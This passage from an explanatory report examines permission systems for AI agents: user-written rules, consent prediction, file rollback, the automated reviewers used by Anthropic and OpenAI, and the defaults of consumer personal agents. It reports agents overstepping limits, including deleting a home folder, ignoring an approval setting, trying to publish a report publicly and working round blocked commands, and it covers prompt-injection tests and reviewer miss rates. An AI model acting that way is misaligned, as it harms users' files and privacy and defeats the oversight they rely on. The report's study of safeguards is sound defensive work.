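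The rule-writers did worse than people who reviewed every action, and the difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They also did worse than the group helped by an automated reviewer, but that difference was smaller and was not significant after the correction. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment ended, but the result was similar for the first 16 alone.

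A rule also needs software that recognises which actions it covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorise tools by their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. When the program referred uncertain cases to the user, it missed 11 per cent of the tools it should have caught and needlessly interrupted or blocked 7 per cent of the others. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the program might do better on ordinary ones, but it included no tools with dishonest descriptions. Yan considers the program too unreliable to act as a security boundary by itself.

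Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. If a user keeps approving messages to her sister, the agent could offer to send those without asking, while still asking before it messages anyone else. That seems more realistic than expecting her to foresee every case on the first day.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Some researchers would rather have software work out the rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service, choosing from "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" and "never". In five of the 20, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

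The researchers then built a program to predict the answers. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, age and attitude to privacy, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The program was right 85.1 per cent of the time.

That is less impressive than it sounds. Wu and colleagues tested their program only on the lasting answers, "always" and "never", and left out cases where people wanted to decide again next time. Of these answers, 69 per cent were "always", so a program that said yes to everything would have scored 69 per cent. Their program scored 66.9 per cent without any of the person's past decisions, and 77.7 per cent with decisions from one to four earlier questions.

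The program's errors also matter more than its average accuracy, because it predicted consent for 15.2 per cent of the data that people had said they would never share. Deciding only when it was confident raised its accuracy to 94.4 per cent, but it then covered only about a quarter of requests, and the user would still have to decide the rest.

For the weekend trip, the program would be more reliable about sharing the destination, where a mistake matters less, than about sharing payment details. It was right 95.5 per cent of the time about travel destinations, but only 59.1 per cent about payment details. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals of something the person would have allowed, which are safer than wrongly sharing the details but would hold up the booking.

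A deeper problem with learning from past approvals is that people approve things they wouldn't want if they understood them. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. None of them gave only the permissions their tasks required. A program trained on these choices would learn their misunderstandings along with their preferences. It would then stop showing them the requests, so they would have fewer chances to notice their mistakes.

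The right permission can also depend on context. A user who gives a hotel abroad her passport number hasn't agreed to give it to every host. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update permissions from individual decisions without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. Only six of the 21 systems clearly allowed people to change or withdraw a permission later. Wu and colleagues want users to be able to change or withdraw permissions, and to decide uncertain cases themselves. Their study covers only data sharing, so it isn't evidence that software can predict which payments or messages someone would approve.

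### Undoing damage to files

If an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, the user doesn't have to predict them. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose agents often damage files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

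Of the 207 cases of harm or attack, 44 per cent involved changed or overwritten files, 39 per cent deletions and 17 per cent leaked secrets. Many cases affected files outside the project. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases involved some permanent loss, 29 per cent took a lot of work to repair and 31 per cent were easy to fix.

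In 68 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted to its mistake, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 28 reports, the software had dropped an instruction when it shortened the conversation, as happened to Yue. Another 80 involved people who had turned off approval prompts, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what a command would do.

Public reports can't show how often agents damage files, but they do show that the harm takes many forms, so it is hard to prevent with a list of forbidden commands. For example, an agent blocked from using the usual delete command can write a short program that deletes the file instead.

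Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, software that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS keeps the original and stores the change separately. After each command, it lists the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them; the agent can't accept them for her. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

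The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documents. Claude Code alone caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the originals were preserved until the user accepted the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the average number of prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4, and the success rate did not fall.

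The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. Zhong and colleagues also didn't test whether people would spot the damage in the final review. A non-expert shown a list of 2,000 rearranged photos might well accept it without reading it. Reversibility still helps her if she can undo the changes a week later, when she notices that a photo is missing.

### Messages, bookings and money

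YoloFS works because one program controls every copy of the file. Much of what a personal agent does affects other people, who don't have to cooperate in undoing it:

| Action | What the user can take back |
|---|---|
| Drafting a message | Everything, because nobody else has seen it |
| Adding a calendar entry | Everything, unless it sent invitations |
| Moving email to the trash | Everything, until something empties the trash |
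| Booking a room | Whatever the cancellation terms allow |
| Paying a deposit | The money, if the host or card company returns it |
| Posting that she is away | The post, but not copies or what people have already read |
| Telling the host about her friend's operation | Nothing, once the host has read it |

Before taking any irreversible steps, the agent can draft the message, fill in the booking form and put the trip in the calendar, then show the user everything together for a single decision.

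Yan suggests a short countdown before some actions take effect, so that the user can cancel them. If an agent waits ten minutes before sending a message, the user can stop it only if they look at their phone in that time. A user who misses the countdown because they are cooking has had no real choice. It would be safer to hold a message containing private information until the user replies, though this brings back the approval prompt.

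Sometimes she can pay to make a booking reversible. Suppose a refundable room costs €12 more than one with a non-refundable €240 deposit. If she would notice a wrong booking in time to cancel it, the refundable room is worth the extra €12 when the agent books wrongly more than once in 20 trips. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than that, the refundable room costs more than it saves on average, though she might still choose it to avoid losing €240.

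### Methods in products and methods in papers

Products had adopted only some of these methods by spring 2026. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April. Many of the products they name are programming agents.

| Method | Papers about it | Products using it, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, services or networks an agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
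| Approval of individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Rules written by users | 13 | 14 |
| Labels for private or untrusted data | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's intent | 5 | 0 |

Despite the last zero, at least one product let a model judge an agent's actions. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June and found signs of automated reviewers in Claude and Codex. By August, Claude Code used such a reviewer by default. The surveys may have defined the method differently, and products were also changing quickly.

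Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because some of the necessary information exists only in the user's head, such as whether her friend would mind the host knowing about the operation. This is a better argument than their claim that so many companies kept people involved because human judgement is more reliable. Adoption is weak evidence for that, since an approval prompt is also easy to build. They acknowledge that current methods require too much of people, and that permissions tend to grow as users click "always allow", with nothing to reduce them again.

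None of the 21 academic proposals that Michael and Roesner examined fully combined low effort for users, precisely stated rules and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model's judgement. Each of these features appeared in about half of the proposals.

The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to decide with little explanation. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT required. In Claude, they chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. After a user let Cowork delete files in a folder, an old session kept that permission when she reopened it, and the researchers found no setting in the app to revoke it.

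## Automated reviewers that approve actions in the user's place

Isolation and undo can't determine whether an agent should send a particular message or pay a particular host. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic handed most of these decisions to automated reviewers. Both companies introduced the reviewers for programmers first, and Anthropic then added them to its apps for everyone else.

### From preview to default in seven months

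Anthropic calls its version auto mode and released a preview in March 2026 for teams using Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans. Programmers who had never changed the setting moved to auto mode. Those who had chosen a different default kept it, although Anthropic asked some of them whether they wanted to switch. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

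On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Until then, those apps had asked users before taking many ordinary actions. For example, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude asked by default before sharing, moving or trashing a file in Google Drive. Under the new default, an automated check presumably makes such decisions.

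### How auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't review everything. The table shows how Claude Code handled different actions in November 2026, based on documentation from Anthropic.

| What Claude tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read or search files | It goes ahead, but the first read outside the working folder prompts the user |
| Change files in the working folder | It goes ahead, except for some protected files |
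| Do something covered by a narrow rule the user wrote | The rule usually decides |
| Run other commands, or use the web and connected services | The reviewer usually decides |
| Erase the whole disk or the user's home folder | Neither the reviewer nor a standing permission can approve it |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that is a language model. The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, including the one awaiting a decision, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. A separate program scans those contents for signs of prompt injection and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

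If the reviewer doesn't see Claude's explanations, Claude can't use them to talk it into a bad decision. Withholding web pages protects the reviewer from strangers' instructions but also deprives it of useful facts. On the weekend trip, the reviewer would see a proposed payment of €240 but not the host's listing, so it couldn't check whether €240 was the right deposit.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other sets of inputs. The reviewer became worse at stopping overeager actions when it also received Claude's messages and the results of Claude's actions. When it received only the actions, without user messages, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

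The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders the case step by step before making a final decision. It is instructed to check what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it, since an action can serve the user's goal and still be unauthorised.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. Claude found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else. By the same reasoning, "cancel my booking" wouldn't authorise an agent to cancel whichever booking looked most likely.

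### Blocks, approvals and the return to manual mode

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. According to Anthropic, the user can clear most blocks by describing exactly the action she wants. If the same rules governed the trip, "sort out Saturday" wouldn't let the agent cancel a dinner reservation, but "cancel the table at Rosa's on Saturday" would. Her approval would normally cover only that cancellation.

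The user can't authorise everything this way. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending the user's code or passwords somewhere external. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add other actions that the reviewer must always block, even if an employee asks for them.

Auto mode pauses after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This prevents an agent from trying one risky step after another until the reviewer approves one. Users can't change either threshold. Anthropic notes that approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode, so a user who may not have seen a prompt for hours can restore automatic approval with one careless click, just after the reviewer has repeatedly blocked the agent.

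### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works in a sandbox and requests a review only for actions the sandbox doesn't allow, such as contacting a new website or changing files elsewhere on the computer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

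OpenAI's reviewer has more information than Anthropic's. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates and the relevant results of earlier actions, and it can look up missing facts. A similar reviewer for the trip could open the listing and confirm the deposit. It would also read anything else the host had written there, so it would need its own protection against planted instructions.

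After a refusal, Codex is instructed not to seek the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse it again.

In tests on made-up cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3 per cent of actions that overstepped an agent's instructions. It stopped 99.3 per cent of prompt injections of three serious kinds. When OpenAI included other kinds, such as destructive deletions, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent, although its researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues don't regard Auto-review as a guarantee of security, because testers misled it into approving commands. They also don't expect it to stop a model that hides its intentions.

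### Tests of auto mode and who arranged them

Besides its study of professional testers, Anthropic published three comparisons in August. It ran one of them itself, using real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that allowed the company to use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

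Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures don't measure how common such harm is overall, because they leave out unflagged sessions.

The comparison also can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto explains that he switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each step by hand. If many programmers do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they involve more dangerous work.

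In the second comparison, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted made-up attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and when Apollo tested it again, its miss rate had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent.

That result covers both the attacks Anthropic had studied and a separate set it never received. The improvement carried over to the separate set, where the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The result provides little evidence about ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in normal use. The company calls the work a two-week pilot and doesn't say whether it paid Apollo. It also doesn't report how many harmless actions the strengthened reviewer wrongly blocked.

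The third comparison comes from a test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned and presumably paid for. Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times against each model. The attacks would have caused irreversible harm if they had succeeded outside the test.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three recent Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
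| Recent Claude models with no reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with no reviewer | 19.03% |

Even without a reviewer, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test therefore provides good evidence about those models but very little about their reviewer. It provides more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, which reduced successful attacks from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42. The comparison excluded the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

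Anthropic seems to trust its reviewer. Its staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode, and one said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". That claim seems too optimistic, given the 7 per cent that still got through in Apollo's tests.

### What the error rates mean over 100,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful. That share is invented, but published error rates give a rough idea of how many harmful actions different reviewers would miss and how many harmless ones they would block or ask about.

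| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed, of 100 | Harmless actions blocked or queried, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| A user asked about every action, who performs like Anthropic's testers | 86 | 99,900 |
| Auto mode's quick decision alone | 7 | about 8,500 |
| Auto mode with both steps | 17 | about 400 |
| Auto-review | 10 | about 70 |

The auto mode figures come from Anthropic's tests in March. Adding the slower decision to the quick one avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions. Anthropic measured the 17 per cent miss rate on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The miss rate on made-up attempts to leak data was 5.7 per cent.

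Auto mode has probably improved since then, judging by its miss rates of 11 per cent in the tester study and 7 per cent in Apollo's. But Anthropic did not publish a matching false-alarm rate for either figure, and a reviewer can always lower its miss rate by blocking more actions.

The Auto-review row relies on two rougher assumptions. The first is that every refusal in OpenAI's snapshot was a false alarm, although some may have been correct. The second is that every harmful action reaches the reviewer, although harmful actions inside the sandbox wouldn't. The number of false alarms is low largely because the sandbox handles 93 per cent of actions without a review.

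Many wrong blocks would not interrupt the user, since the agent often finds another way to continue. In OpenAI's snapshot, three in seven refusals led to a question. If the same proportion held for auto mode's 400 wrong blocks, the user would get about 170 needless questions. Even if Codex's manual mode asked about only 7,200 of the 100,000 actions, as the snapshot implies, auto mode would still save the user a lot of clicking.

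Her answers to the remaining questions might be no better than before. In this example, auto mode would correctly block 83 actions and wrongly block 400, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms. A user who looks into a block will usually find nothing wrong, as with browser warnings about a site's identity.

An agent that takes 100 actions a day would need nearly three years to reach 100,000. With 17 misses in that time, a harmful action would get past the reviewer about once every two months. Across a million such users, about 17,000 harmful actions would get through each day. Most would presumably be minor, but a company choosing a default for everyone has to consider the total.

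### Obvious damage and unclear consent

These calculations ignore that some harmful actions are harder to catch than others. Anthropic examined auto mode's misses and found that in most of them the reviewer had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user, based on a vague request or an earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

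This weakness matters more for a personal agent than for a programming one, because more of its decisions depend on what the user wants. Suppose the host asks for the user's home address before confirming the room. Some users would send it without a thought, but one who lives alone might not want a stranger to know which flat will be empty that weekend. The reviewer can't tell which the user would prefer from "Organise my weekend trip", and a more capable reviewer couldn't either unless something else it had received contained the answer.

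Anthropic says auto mode blocks messages that give sensitive details to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. The listed examples come mostly from programming, such as internal file paths and account identifiers. A strict reading would stop the agent from giving the host her address or mentioning her friend's operation. But it would probably also block her phone number and arrival time, which the host may need, and she would soon be answering prompts again. A looser reading would require the reviewer to guess which details she minds sharing.

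Auto mode can also create more of these guesses by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. If the agent asked at the start whether the host could have her address, the reviewer could check the action against her answer. Without that answer, the reviewer has to infer consent, which it does poorly.

There is still a good case for a reviewer here. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode stopped it. An agent at home might fail to attach holiday photos to an email and put them on a public page instead. A busy user could easily approve a request to "upload photos" without asking where they were going, while the reviewer checks the destination every time, even in a long session.

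A reviewer that makes mistakes is still worth having if it does better than the person it replaces. Almost any competent reviewer would improve on Anthropic's testers. Yan's non-programmers did much better, missing about 40 per cent of unrequested actions when they reviewed everything. If auto mode missed 17 per cent of such actions, it would clearly do better than they did. But if it missed half of the privacy mistakes, replacing the user with it would put her privacy at greater risk, even if it protected her files.

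### What programmers can change and ordinary users can't

Programmers can adjust auto mode by listing the services they trust and describing in plain language what the reviewer should block or allow, although they mostly do this through settings files or commands. Anthropic warns that a new list discards the built-in rules unless it includes a short marker for them. A non-expert would have little chance of noticing the omission.

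Some experienced users have made auto mode stricter about the actions personal agents often perform. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. He told Vorwerck that he didn't like Claude to "just act on my behalf" when communicating with someone. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out.

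Ordinary users have simpler choices. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August, lists three modes: Claude can ask before each action, let the automated reviewer check its actions, or skip approvals altogether. Users can also keep a list of approved websites. The guide doesn't describe a way to tell the reviewer, for example, that messages to a user's sister are fine but messages to strangers need approval.

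She could type such a rule into the conversation. In Claude Code, the reviewer treats an instruction such as "wait until I review" as a reason to block matching actions until the user withdraws the instruction. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Programmers can write a permanent rule in their settings instead.

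In the browser, fixed limits restrict some actions that users could otherwise write rules about. According to the August guide, Claude can't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails in any mode, and must get explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information into a website. On the weekend trip, it could therefore look for rooms but not pay the deposit. These limits protect people who never open the settings, though Claude still has to recognise which information is sensitive.

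### The evidence behind the October change

In the October announcement, Anthropic said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across all its products. There is reason to expect some benefit in the other apps, since leaking a password is dangerous in any of them. But Anthropic's data cover only Claude Code. They include no miss rate or false-alarm rate for reviewing personal messages, bookings or calendar changes, and no comparison with non-experts making those decisions themselves. The company says outside experts tested the reviewer in its browser agent, but the permissions guide gives no results.

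A convincing test would use everyday tasks and ask people beforehand what they would allow. It would then compare those wishes with the reviewer's decisions and with the answers people give to prompts after weeks of use. The reviewer could well match their wishes more closely than their own answers do. For now, the default is based on results from programming and a reasonable guess that they also apply to everyday tasks.

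Ordinary users may not know that the default has changed. Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps, which run to early November, have no entry for it, although the apps may show their own notice. The notes also list a feature that lets American subscribers link their bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude to view balances and ask questions about money. Linking these accounts gives Claude more private information that could end up in a message.

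In its browser guide, Anthropic advises people not to rely on the reviewer alone for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. They should stay close and check what Claude does, or consider switching back to manual approval. On the weekend trip, this advice applies to the message to the host and the deposit, the two steps the user most needs checked while she cooks.

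## Default permissions in the personal agents launched in late 2026

Anthropic's advice to stay close and check is hard to follow with an agent whose main attraction is that it works while its user is away. By December 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI were offering such agents to the public. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) says that in June and July the company extended Gemini Spark to most of the countries where its Gemini apps work. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta announced Muse on 8 September. OpenAI presented its agents, which it calls dots, on 29 September and opened them to subscribers of its $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December.

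The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers when OpenAI opened dots to the Plus plan, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Few of these people are likely to study the settings before using an agent, so the default permissions will determine what most of their agents do.

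### The defaults side by side

The table is based on the companies' own descriptions and, for dots, also on news reports by journalists who read OpenAI's help pages. The descriptions date from different months, and any of the companies may have changed its settings since.

| | Muse (September) | Gemini Spark (August) | Dots (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | A remote browser and computer, or the user's own Chrome browser | A cloud computer, plus the user's own computer if she connects it |
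| What it may read at the start | Its conversations with the user. Anything else before she connects an app: unknown | Gemini chats, her location, apps already connected to Gemini and, in her own browser, sites where she is logged in | Apps already connected to ChatGPT, and earlier ChatGPT conversations |
| What it does without asking | Makes plans and suggestions. Full list: unknown | Searches and summarises mail. Full list: unknown | Reads connected apps and saves notes. Full list: unknown |
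| What it asks about | "Sensitive actions", such as sending email and buying things | Browsing tasks, messages, purchases, web forms and changes to her data | Using saved logins, every purchase and other "important actions" |
| What it never does | See passwords or payment details. Forbidden actions: unknown | Tasks that Google recognises as prohibited | Change a password. During background research, it also can't send messages, edit content in apps or control a browser |
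| Rules the user can set | Which apps it connects to, and whether it may only read email or also send it | Which apps it connects to, and whether it may browse on a device. Rules for particular actions: unknown | Whether it may take an action alone, must ask first or may not take it at all |
| Who may use it | Adults in the United States, mostly free | Google AI Ultra subscribers, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria; AI Pro subscribers in the United States | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, and Enterprise customers. Plus users must be adults |

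The companies mostly explain their approval prompts by example. A user who reads that her agent asks before "sending an email" can't tell whether it would also ask before accepting a calendar invitation or cancelling a dinner reservation.

### Muse and the Sentinel

Muse users chat with the agent in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each user's agent has its own virtual machine with a browser. The machine also stores the user's data and the credentials for any service they connect, and Meta designed it so that other people's agents can't reach it.

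A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse. The Sentinel must approve any action by Muse before it reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, it lets outgoing traffic through if an existing policy authorises it. Otherwise, it can block the action or refer it to the user.

On the weekend trip, the Sentinel might let Muse search a booking site under a policy that allows ordinary browsing. When Muse tries to pay the €240 deposit, the Sentinel would hold the payment until the user approves it. If an instruction hidden in a listing caused Muse to try to send the user's bank emails to an unknown server, the Sentinel should block the transfer. These examples are illustrative because Meta's launch post doesn't list the policies.

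The Sentinel addresses the main weakness in Operator's confirmations, which was that Operator alone decided when to ask the user. Nothing else stopped it from ordering the $31 eggs. If Muse made the same mistake, the Sentinel would still have to approve its click on the order button.

That protection depends on the two agents making different mistakes, which is less likely if both read the same web pages. Meta's launch post doesn't describe what the Sentinel reads or give a miss rate. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

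A policy can also be too broad, like the network filter that let Cowork upload files to an attacker's account. The Sentinel would have to check what Muse sends, as well as where it sends it, to catch such leaks.

### Hidden credentials and read-only email

Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, including passwords that the user types into its browser. Mathrubhumi reports that Muse works with surrogate tokens. In the usual form of this technique, the agent handles a stand-in for the password, and separate software replaces it with the real password just before it is used. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing the data it holds gets only the stand-in.

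Hiding a password from the agent doesn't limit what it can do once it is logged in. Muse can cancel the wrong room on a booking site without seeing the password. Payments have an extra safeguard, because Link, a checkout service that also offers purchase protections, gives Muse a card number that works only once. A dishonest shop can't charge that number again, though it can still keep the first payment.

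The choice between reading and sending email is more useful to a non-expert because she can understand it without technical knowledge. For the weekend trip, Muse needs her email only to find the dates. It can contact the host through the booking site, so she could refuse it permission to send email without losing anything. But she makes this choice when she connects her account, perhaps weeks before the trip, and if she expects to want help with replies, she will probably allow both.

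Read-only access also doesn't keep her mail private if Muse can browse, because an agent can leak text by entering it in a web form. Meta has tried to reduce this risk inside the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE reports that the design keeps trusted data away from the internet and from the part of Muse that takes actions. This resembles splitting the trip between two agents, and somebody still has to decide what information the part that books the room may receive.

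Meta also planned to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This encryption would stop Meta from reading the user's data but wouldn't affect what Muse sends to other people.

### Gemini Spark and the need for supervision

Google's agent, Gemini Spark, asks for permission more often. The August version of Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says that Chrome first asks the user to let Spark use the browser on her device. Spark then asks for confirmation before every browsing task and shows her which sites it plans to use. Google also designed it to ask before it sends messages, changes her data, buys something or submits a web form. When a site requires a password or card details, Spark may pause and ask her to take control.

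Showing a plan first is a good idea, since Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts. A non-expert can easily judge a plan to search two booking sites for the second weekend in May. But she approves it before Spark has found a host, so she doesn't yet know what the host will ask about her. Google warns that Spark may give websites her name, contact details, files and other information she might find sensitive.

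Her exposure also depends on which browser Spark uses. In her own Chrome, Spark has access to every site where she is logged in, although Google restricts it to sites relevant to the task. In the remote browser, Spark has to stop at a login page until she signs in. Google then saves the login data for later sessions, so signing in once works much like a standing permission until she or Google deletes the data. If she closes her laptop during a task, Spark may switch from her own browser to the remote one. Few non-experts would know which browser their agent was using, or that the browser affects what it can access.

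Google calls Spark experimental, admits that its safeguards can fail, and writes, "Your active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". Yet Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once and start new ones on a schedule or in response to an event. Google acknowledges that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. This advice is sensible, but it limits background work to tasks where mistakes hardly matter. For everything else, users have to supervise the agent themselves, and people are bad at monitoring automatic systems that usually work.

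Before the launch, Android Authority found an onboarding screen warning that Spark could in some situations share sensitive information or buy things without asking. This is consistent with the help page, because an agent can fail to ask even when its designers intended it to. OpenAI admitted that Operator could fail in this way.

### What dots may do

In September, OpenAI's dots looked like a product for professionals. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes a financial analyst who thought this focus on professionals would be a relief for Meta. By December, OpenAI was also promoting dots for household jobs, such as noticing a higher internet bill and looking for a better deal.

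Each of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, works on its own cloud computer. At first, built-in rules determine which actions a dot takes alone and which need the user's approval, according to OpenAI's launch post, quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Users can change these defaults with Custom Rules. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that they can let the dot take an action alone, require approval, or block the action.

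An action that no rule blocks may still be stopped. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that an automated reviewer uses the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements to check actions that could affect her accounts or share information. Some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, always go back to her. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* adds that other safeguards can pause or stop a dot when they detect malicious instructions.

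Custom Rules offer the same three choices as the rules in Yan's experiment, where most people chose "ask" and so decided little in advance. OpenAI's rules apply to specific actions instead of broad categories, which should make it easier to write one that matches what the user wants. But users have to open the app settings to write a rule, so most non-experts will presumably keep the built-in ones.

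### Reading in the background

When a dot has no assignment, it can still read the user's connected apps and look for something useful to do, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. For the weekend trip, a dot might notice that the user and her friend had agreed on dates, and offer to find a room before she asked.

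Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages on the limits of this unprompted research. A dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its tools can't send messages, change content in apps or control a browser. Neither the dot nor a Custom Rule can lift these restrictions.

This is the best default of the three products for someone who never changes a setting. An instruction planted in an email can't make the dot forward that person's mail during background research, because the dot has no forwarding tool. The protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack or the user reading a confirmation prompt.

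A dot's notes are a weak point because an instruction that gets into them could affect the dot days later, when it is working on an assignment and can send messages. Anthropic warns of the same problem with long-term memory in general. As of September, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories, so they couldn't look for such an instruction. In December, they still couldn't delete just one memory. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that the user has to delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained.

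Search Engine Journal reports that dots share app permissions with ChatGPT and Codex, so many users will also have chosen what a dot can read before dots existed. Someone who connected her email in spring to ask ChatGPT about one delivery may have given a dot access to it in December. She had agreed to let a chatbot look something up when she asked, which is a much smaller permission than letting an agent read her mail whenever it is idle. If she notices and disconnects the account, the dot can't read new messages but keeps what it has already saved.

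### GPT-6.1 Astra and staying within scope

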